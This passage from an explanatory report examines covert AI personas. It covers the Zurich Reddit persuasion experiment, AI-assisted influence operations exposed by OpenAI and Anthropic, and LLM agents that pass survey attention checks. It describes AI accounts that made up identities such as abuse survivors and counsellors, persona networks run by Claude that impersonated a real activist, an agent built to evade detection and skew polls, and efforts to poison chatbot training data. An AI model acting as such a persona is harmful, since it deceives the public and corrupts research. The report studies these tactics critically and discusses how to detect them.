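The researchers concluded that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that its personalised replies did better than those of 99% of the forum's regular users.

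### Why these figures are weak evidence

The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply, but did not randomise between AI and human replies. Their figure for humans covers every comment that directly answered a post, including hurried ones by people who may not have cared whether they persuaded the poster. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. A fairer comparison would have randomly assigned some posts to a human who was also trying hard to persuade. The comparison with individual users partly addresses this, and the researchers also adjusted for how quickly the comments appeared, but neither replaces a randomised control.

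The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts were later deleted. If posters who lost interest were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters were unusually open to argument. In the extreme case where none of the deleted posts would have yielded a delta, the AI's overall success rate falls from about 15% to 7%. The human rate might fall too, depending on how the researchers treated deleted posts in calculating it.

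Persuasion looks easy on the forum because its members have asked strangers to argue with them and lose nothing by awarding a delta. A delta can also mean only that the commenter raised a good point. The researchers did not survey the posters, so they could not tell whether anyone's opinion had changed a week later. The people they chose were sure to receive the message and had said they might accept it.

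Some of the posters may have been bots themselves. Members of the forum asked how the researchers could know that whoever replied to their bots was human, and the draft contains no answer.

The comparison between generic and personalised replies is sounder, because the researchers did randomise it. Personalisation added only about one percentage point, but with roughly 160 posts of each kind, the true difference could be anything from 7 points in favour of generic replies to about 10 in favour of personalised ones. The poor result for the model that imitated successful comments fits what Hackenburg's group found about such training.

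According to the draft, no user of the forum ever said they suspected AI, which the researchers took as a sign that such accounts could blend in well. But the forum's rules seem to discourage members from accusing one another of being fake, and when the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that members were free to discuss these accounts. Reddit had also already caught some of the accounts. The CMV Mod Team could list only 13 that were still active, while a later archive contains comments by 33, so Reddit had probably removed about 20 for breaking its terms.

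### What the accounts wrote

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532, using a language model to label each one and then checking samples by hand.

The accounts claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The rape survivor and the trauma counsellor were extreme examples of this routine practice. Claims of formal expertise were much rarer, at 4%. The accounts appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75% of the comments. Nearly all the comments (93%) disagreed with or corrected the poster, but 73% also conceded something.

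Jaidka and Ahmed's broadest figure, that 67% of comments adopted or targeted an identity, is less informative because their examples of targeting include a comment that refers to teenagers in a discussion of mental health. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, although it was the fifth most common of the eight biases they looked for, at 24%.

They report that human comments on the forum make fewer appeals to authority and are less adversarial, but they take this from earlier research, not from the same threads. The archive doesn't show which comments were personalised or which won deltas, so readers can't use it to tell whether the false identities made the comments more persuasive.

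### The reaction

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members on 26 April. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

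The university's ethics committee first told the moderators that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Days later, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

It is still unclear who was responsible. The committee had considered the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university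 says the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, later issued a full apology.

### Was it justified?

The case for the experiment is that the threat is real and hard to study any other way. People who run fake accounts for governments or criminals do not ask for consent, and researchers who label their AI comments are no longer studying covert personas. On this forum, people had at least asked for arguments against their views. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who study misinformation, accept that some research needs deception, because people behave differently if they know that the information may be misleading. But they say participants should know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data, even if they don't know the study's exact purpose.

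Critics objected strongly to the deception in the Reddit experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said it damaged the forum, which can't function if members suspect that they are talking to bots. The researchers did not try to find out how many other bots were already there, though a defender might argue that members' trust was already misplaced if there were any. Counting them might have been a more useful study and would have required no deception.

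In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, explains when researchers may study people without their consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should be worth it. Afterwards, researchers must explain what they did and let people withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community, just as they would ask a school before studying its pupils.

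The Zurich study failed several of these tests. The researchers did not ask the moderators for permission, and the moderators say they would have refused. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen such a persona if she had reviewed the plan.

The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A survivor's account of abuse is evidence that readers would be right to give some weight, unless they knew that a model had made it up. The study therefore mixed the effect of good arguments with that of false testimony, and its design could not separate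 them.

This weakens the argument that the experiment was necessary. A dangerous experiment might be defensible if it answered an important question, but this one lacked the controls to show how persuasive covert personas are. "Bad science is bad ethics," said Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission.

Researchers can answer some questions about bots without disguising the bots as people. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when users knew it was an AI.

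### Awards from bots and apparent humans

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler experiment on Reddit, which varied whether an automated account disclosed that it was a bot. From April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly new users in 12 forums on subjects such as books and personal finance. Their software gave most of the writers a one-dollar award, which appears as a badge below the post, and left the rest as a comparison group. Some awards came from an account that introduced itself as a bot and others from one that seemed human. The accompanying message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

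The awards did not make people more active. Those who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing, but this may well be chance. The strongest of these results has a p-value of 0.009, but with eight kinds of award and two measures of activity, chance alone could produce a result that strong up to about one time in seven. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected figures, and they advise caution in reading the apparent effects.

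People were, however, clearly more likely to reply privately when the award seemed to come from a human. Survey experiments miss this effect because their participants have already agreed to talk. In the conspiracy experiment described earlier, for example, it made little difference whether participants thought they were talking to a person or an AI. Posing as a human may therefore help an operator start a conversation even if it does little to make the argument more convincing.

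An award with a stock message is very different from a political argument, and the researchers avoided politics and other sensitive subjects. They had considered adding comments written by GPT-4, but found it extremely difficult to get varied ones that people would believe a human had written. This is some evidence that convincing covert personas took effort to create, at least with that model.

This study was also done without consent, although the London School of Economics had approved it. Oda and colleagues acknowledge a mild deception, since the "human" accounts were automated and the praise had nothing to do with what the person had written. They plan to explain the study in a public post. They decided against collecting more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. Reddit hid the activity of two of their "human" accounts after six months but took no action against the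 others.

### What a better test would look like

An ethical test of covert personas could begin with a forum whose moderators agree to it. The researchers would tell members that some accounts over the coming months will belong to AI personas posing as people, without saying which accounts or which topics. They would include only members who opt in. Velez's group has shown that people will consent to a study that may involve hidden persuasion. The warning would make some members more suspicious, so the result might understate the effect on unwarned people. The researchers could estimate how much this matters by varying the time between the warning and the first persona's appearance.

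They would then assign people at random to four groups:

| What the person's posts receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Replies from a covert persona | |
| The same replies from an account labelled as AI | Whether the disguise helps |
| Replies from paid human writers arguing the same side | Whether AI does better than people who are trying |
| No added replies | How much the covert persona changes opinion overall |

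The personas should not claim traumatic experiences or professional qualifications, give medical advice, or make false claims about the issue. The experiment then wouldn't measure the effect of false testimony, but researchers could study that in a separate survey and tell participants the truth minutes later. Half of the replies could argue for a policy and half against it, so that the experiment doesn't push the forum in one direction.

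Deltas or likes would not be enough to measure persuasion. The researchers would need to survey people's opinions separately, before the experiment and again a month after it, and record who had opened the replies. Recruiting from voter lists, as Velez's group did, would make bots much less likely among the participants. At the end, the researchers would identify every persona and let people withdraw their data.

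Such a test would have to be large. Velez and colleagues had about 1,300 people in each group of their main comparison, and used several earlier answers from each person to make their estimate more precise. With equally good data, a test would need about 2,800 people per group, or 11,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD. For an effect of 0.1 SD, it would need only about 320 per group. At Velez and colleagues' recruitment rate, getting 11,000 people to finish the study would take more than 20 million emails, so a test for very small effects probably needs the cooperation of a large platform.

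## What is known about covert persona networks in use

Governments and firms that run covert personas publish no results. Outsiders learn about the personas mostly when an AI company catches and bans the operators, and occasionally from leaked papers or from researchers who have followed one website for months. These sources describe real operations, but they rarely include any measure of whether people changed their minds.

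### The warning about swarms

The most prominent warning concerns networks that would mostly run themselves. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keep the same identities and memories over time;
2. work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to the responses of people and platforms;
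4. need little human oversight;
5. can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same messages on rigid schedules. Platforms could catch them because so many independent people were unlikely to behave alike by chance. Accounts in a swarm of language-model personas would differ in their language and habits, so looking for similar behavior would be less effective.

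One danger is synthetic consensus, the false impression that independent people agree. Suppose an operator wants a city to reject a new tram line. Personas first raise the same complaint in unrelated groups, such as a parents' forum and a shopkeepers' page, matching each group's style. They then like and answer one another's posts, which makes the complaint look popular and may lead the platform to show it to more people. A resident who sees it in several places concludes that most of the city opposes the tram. Some residents adopt the supposed majority view, and some repeat it to others, who then hear it from a real person.

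Covert persona networks work because agreement between independent people is good evidence. Suppose each of five strangers has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one operator runs all five, their agreement counts as at most one opinion, so the probability is at most 60%.

Parts of this chain rest on solid evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. They conformed much less often if even one actor gave the right answer. The people in the belief study that Proma's group simulated also tended to move towards the average of the others, though some of that movement may have been chance. People also find a claim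 more believable after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns exploit this by posting the same text from many accounts, and generative AI could make the tactic more effective, according to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*.

On social media, however, a fake majority has to get noticed first, and real users may disagree with it in the same thread.

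Operators have already tried covert persona networks on a small scale. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them. It produced critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash.

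The rest is a forecast by Schroeder's group that a single operator could run thousands of personas, test huge numbers of messages on the public and gradually change how a community talks. The group calls the resulting harms "conditional claims", which depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity.

### A front organisation and seven invented journalists

AI companies grade the operations they catch on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category One means the content stayed within a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of OpenAI's cases had rated above two before October 2026, when the company gave a Russian operation a five and an Iranian one a four.

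OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a Latin American research centre that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. The centre's local staff were real and apparently did not know they worked for Russians. They produced most of its published material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

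Several of their fabrications spread far. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply. The government had to deny the claim. In Peru, by their own account, they impersonated an education authority and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. At least one event took place. After a Polish outlet reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

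The Peruvian hoax was a serious success for its operators. It spread because real schools, journalists and a politician passed it on, and simulated people contributed little to its success.

The Iranian operation relied more on personas. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The follower count is a poor guide to how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions.

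The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which attracted even less attention. The comparison is rough but useful, because the operators and the model were the same and only the route to the public differed. OpenAI found more generally that campaigns that got stories into established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

OpenAI concluded that AI made some of the work easier, but that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. Not every article had to get past an editor, because the operation also posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where staff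 do not review posts beforehand.

The signs of success in both cases are publications, fact-checks and official denials. A denial shows that officials feared a rumour was spreading, but not how many people believed it or what they thought after the denial.

### Personas for hire

A service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 comes closer to the definition of a swarm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. Claude wrote replies and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. So the personas kept their identities, worked on two platforms and responded to what other people wrote, while a human set the aims.

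The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but that count includes actions as slight as liking a stranger's post, which the stranger may never notice. None of the content went viral. This was not necessarily a failure, because Anthropic says the operator deliberately aimed for long-term engagement with moderate views instead. Nobody measured whether the people the personas engaged with changed their opinions.

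By 2026 such services had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, including these six:

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What they built or used | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 "grassroots" posts | 1 |
| An advertising agency in France | About 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
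| A technology firm in Istanbul, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories for video streams | 3 |
| A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts and a front charity | 3 |
| A Russian-speaking organiser in the Central African Republic | A local radio station | 4 |

The thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia rank below a single radio station on the scale because the station already had listeners and the accounts had to find them. Even a rating of three can mean little, since the scale measures where content appears, not who believes it. The Bangladeshi videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that shared them.

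The French agency shows how little work the writing now takes. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. For comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election, employed about 400 people and produced nearly 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But most of the French network's articles drew little visible response.

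Some customers of these services may themselves be getting fooled. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but the seller's software produced those figures, and a user could set how many artificial views each target should get. A client has no easy way to tell whether such figures reflect real influence.

One of the most troubling of the nine cases is rated only two on a scale that measures how widely content spreads. People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and hold live political conversations with his contacts under his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This was in effect a digital twin of the activist, built without his consent. The operators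 also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Someone there could be in real danger after confiding in someone posing as a friend, but the scale gives almost no weight to harm that falls on a few people.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Takedown reports describe what operators did with AI but not what they would have done without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. From 20 September, they used a language model to rewrite them. The researchers knew this partly because the model's notes to the operators sometimes appeared in the published text, including a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article.

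The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. They chose the busier period because output had dropped in the last two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators hired people or changed their plans at the same time.

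The articles also covered crime, guns and international news more often, and the increase in coverage of crime and guns remained after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Because a model could add the political slant, the operators no longer needed sources that already had it and could also rewrite mainstream news.

Wack's group also reports that the range of topics widened, but its main measure of this is less convincing. The researchers calculated how evenly each article was spread across 28 topics, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered a wider range. A site with 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score close to zero.

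With AI, the operators published more articles, and these were about as persuasive as the earlier ones in a survey experiment. Nobody measured what the site's actual readers came to believe.

DC Weekly helped spread the lie that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. But Wack and colleagues describe the site's dozen or so major false stories as carefully crafted, and think the many news articles it rewrote with AI served mainly to make the site look genuine. On that reading, people rather than AI devised the yacht story.

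### The GoLaxy papers

The most ambitious publicly known plans are those of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed 399 pages of its internal documents in August 2025, and the university has since published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

GoLaxy specialises in profiling. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), its database holds detailed files on 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly equal to Taiwan's population. One project was to simulate the preferences and speech of target audiences and create at least 100 personas able to converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. This would combine study and persuasion, using simulated members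 of the public as a model for covert personas that address the real public. The company's listed clients include a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

Much less is known about what GoLaxy has done with all this. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to the company. It based this partly on the fact that GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. According to the documents, creating convincing accounts in large numbers without detection remained a bottleneck. The company claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, according to a New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database, but the documents contain no measurement of changed opinions to support this.

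Some of the papers are also sales material, apparently written to impress senior figures at the Academy, and such documents can make an organisation look much better equipped than it is. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that leaked documents described an AI assistant that would help Russia's security service search the media and restricted databases, but that the contractor never delivered a working system.

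GoLaxy could still be harmful even if it has oversold its product. Its customers clearly want one that works, and the models available to it have improved greatly since 2023, when some of its papers were written. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion for profit, mostly at home but increasingly on Western social media.

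### The American elections of 2026

The documented attempts to influence Americans in the election year were small. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators from China tried to exploit worries about energy prices and new data centres, and invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. A related campaign spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. It received the lowest rating on the scale, and most of its posts got little or no observable engagement. The Iranian operation with the seven journalists also touched on American politics, though it was mainly about the war between the two countries.

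None of these cases involves an attempt to swing a particular race in November. But reports can appear months after the activity they describe. Anthropic's September report, for instance, includes activity from the previous December. Reports of operations that were active in the last weeks of the campaign may therefore not appear until 2027.

### What takedown reports leave out

An AI company sees only the operators it detects using its own models. As OpenAI explains in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), operators may use different AI models for different parts of their work. The same network can therefore appear as two unrelated cases. OpenAI found signs that "Dark Clark" was connected to Politology, a successor to the influence branch of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, and Anthropic linked the organiser of the Central African radio operation to Politology too. Neither company would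 have known from its own logs that Politology was at work on both continents.

Banning an account doesn't always end the operation. Anthropic has seen some banned or frustrated users switch to open-source models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). An operator who runs such a model privately won't appear in an AI company's takedown reports.

The operators who get caught are probably clumsier than average. Linvill points out that the Russians' habit of having ChatGPT write their reports helped OpenAI catch them. Suppose 20 of 100 active operations are skilled. If companies catch half of the 80 clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones, they will find 42 operations, two of them skilled. Readers of the companies' reports would then think about 5% of operations are skilled, when the true share is 20%.

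Companies also choose which cases to publish, which creates a bias in the other direction. Anthropic says that its nine cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. Published cases may therefore be more sophisticated than most of those companies catch, while the cases they catch may be less sophisticated than those they miss. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other.

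Low reach is also partly a result of AI companies banning the operators. Anthropic banned the French agency before its network could build a real audience, so the network's low reach doesn't show how it would have done after two more years. AI companies also can't follow content through their own systems once it is published, so they have to rely on other platforms and public sources.

Operators' own claims are not reliable evidence of what their networks achieved, because an employee who has to justify a budget has as much reason to exaggerate as a company that sells fake followers. The Russians behind "Dark Clark", for example, sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

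### Is success invisible or rare?

The case for alarm is that clumsy operators are overrepresented among the known cases. If a persona network worked perfectly, nobody would report it, and its views would pass for public opinion. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson warn of propaganda made "to slip silently into our everyday digital discussions". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the requests of a single ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement revealed to OpenAI part of what it considered a large and sustained campaign against critics of the government. Had that user been more careful, OpenAI might have known much less about the campaign.

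On this view, counting likes and replies also misses much of the harm. Harassment by hundreds of personas can drive a journalist out of public life without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which gets few human visitors but duplicates its articles across hundreds of web addresses, apparently so that AI developers will collect the text as training data. If that works, an operation with almost no human readers could still affect the answers millions of people get from chatbots. Exposing the personas can even help their operator, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

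Sceptics reply that reaching an audience was always harder than writing the messages. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that operators who can't present their content credibly to an audience will struggle, however much they generate. The cases since then mostly support this. The operations that spread furthest used radio stations, editors, schools and politicians, while fake accounts in networks mostly interacted with one another. Even an elaborate Russian-origin campaign built around a false institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, seems to have reached relatively few people.

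The best measurement of opinion also supports the sceptics. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election. But on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder's group cites this result and adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that its human staff faced.

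Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics about elections. Suppose a network gets the attention of 1% of the voters in a state with five million of them, and 2% of those people, or 1,000 voters, switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. This would decide only an extremely close race. To matter more often, the network would have to reach far more people, which would also make it easier to notice.

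The evidence so far favours the sceptics on fake accounts that try to win elections. It is much weaker on slow changes in what people consider normal, because none of these reports tried to measure them. But those who are alarmed can't treat a lack of evidence as proof of hidden operations, since there would also be no evidence if no operations existed. Synthetic consensus, at least, should be detectable without identifying who is behind it, because people exposed to it would overestimate how many others share the promoted view. Pollsters can check this by asking people both what they think and what they believe most others think.

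## Personas that answer real surveys in secret

Asking people what they think others believe can expose a false consensus only if the respondents are people. Many polls and experiments recruit through opt-in platforms, where anyone can sign up and earn a small payment for each survey. Someone can sign up and have a language model answer the questions. The model then stands in for a person, much as a simulated respondent does, but the researcher unknowingly counts its answers as human.

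### An agent built to pass

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether a model could pass as a human survey respondent. Westwood built an agent in which one part read the survey and entered the answers, and another used OpenAI's o4-mini to choose them. Each run began with an invented person's age, race, education, income, party and state. The agent kept track of its earlier answers, so an 88-year-old persona with grown children reported spending no time at children's sports events.

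Pollsters try to catch careless respondents with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Westwood gave 20 of these to each of 300 personas, and they made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts. The personas also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people could do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, where success would have shown they weren't human. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents, and a standard survey pays respondents $1.50.

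The agent's task is easier than a simulated respondent's, because each answer only has to look plausible. Westwood did not compare the agent's average answers with a human sample's. For most of the tests, he also skipped the slow step of entering answers on the survey page. The 99.8% result therefore shows that attention checks don't stop a language model, but it doesn't show how often a company that monitors typing and mouse movements would catch one.

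An agent can also be instructed to give false answers that favour a political party. One such instruction moved the share of personas choosing the Republican in a question about the 2028 election from 38% to either 97% or 1%, depending on which party it favoured, while the personas still reported their own party as before. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

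These numbers are small because the leads were small. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. A false lead larger than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 answers. But Westwood did not infiltrate any of these polls. An attacker would need accounts on the panel a poll uses, and the panel would have to invite those accounts to that poll.

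In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that passing a single survey is much easier than surviving on a panel whose operator compares each account's devices and behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for Prolific, a large recruitment platform, and another used to advise it. They also complain that Westwood's critique lumps together people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain panel accounts without human involvement. Evidence that the first group is common is little help in judging how common the third is.

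### How often people paste in a chatbot's answers

The alarming figures mostly concern people who use chatbots to answer surveys. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that a third of online survey-takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. An earlier version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), had described "up to 45%" of submissions as evidently involving a language model. The more cautious published wording is better, since people copy and paste for other reasons too.

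The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, in which Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 survey and task submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of these, and the rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

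Yet 68% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, and using ChatGPT once in three years was enough to count. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. They had little reason to stop, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI.

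The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample left out people who seldom or never use ChatGPT. It is also an average over every kind of task, and the rate may be higher for surveys that ask for written answers. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves.

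The platform matters even more. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a chatbot, compared with 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. They saw no sign of agents taking the survey on their own.

### How many respondents are agents

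In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They report that agents made up 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform. The agents on MTurk were probably old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers had chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures.

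According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector built by Prolific was tested in a trial and correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Prolific also paid for the trial, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

An academic team, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), has since published a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The team started with 211 people who took the survey in person, which confirmed that they were human. Some supposed AI tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The five best tests together flagged every commercial agent that worked alone, but only 2.4% of the people.

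On the seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that used MTurk. If 2.4% of real people fail by mistake, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents. But with only 200 respondents, the difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. People at home may also paste text or look up answers, which can trigger the same tests. This may be why Zhang's group found higher rates than Gordon's on most platforms.

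The group also asked outside experts to build agents that could pass the tests. All six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests failed. A seventh, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, was never detected. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was too slow and expensive to earn money. That makes fraud for payment less worrying, but someone who wants to change a poll's result doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 false responses would cost about $324, though the attacker would still need the accounts and advance knowledge of the tests.

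Agents are becoming hard to detect from their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that AI-text detectors easily caught simple chatbot use but did little better than chance against agents with detailed personas. Combining clues about respondents' behaviour worked better.

Even a good detector can flag many honest people when cheating is rare. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its check on written answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions involve a chatbot and the check catches 90 of them. It will also flag about 59 of the 9,900 honest ones, so roughly 40% of the flagged submissions will be honest.

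### Fraud that has little to do with AI

People were faking survey answers long before they had chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money and trade account numbers on Facebook. Researchers often mistook them for bots because many lived in other countries and spoke little English.

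Such fraud can mislead the public about national trends. Using YouGov polls, the Bible Society reported in 2025 that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. It withdrew the report in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. A long-running British survey had shown no such revival among young adults.

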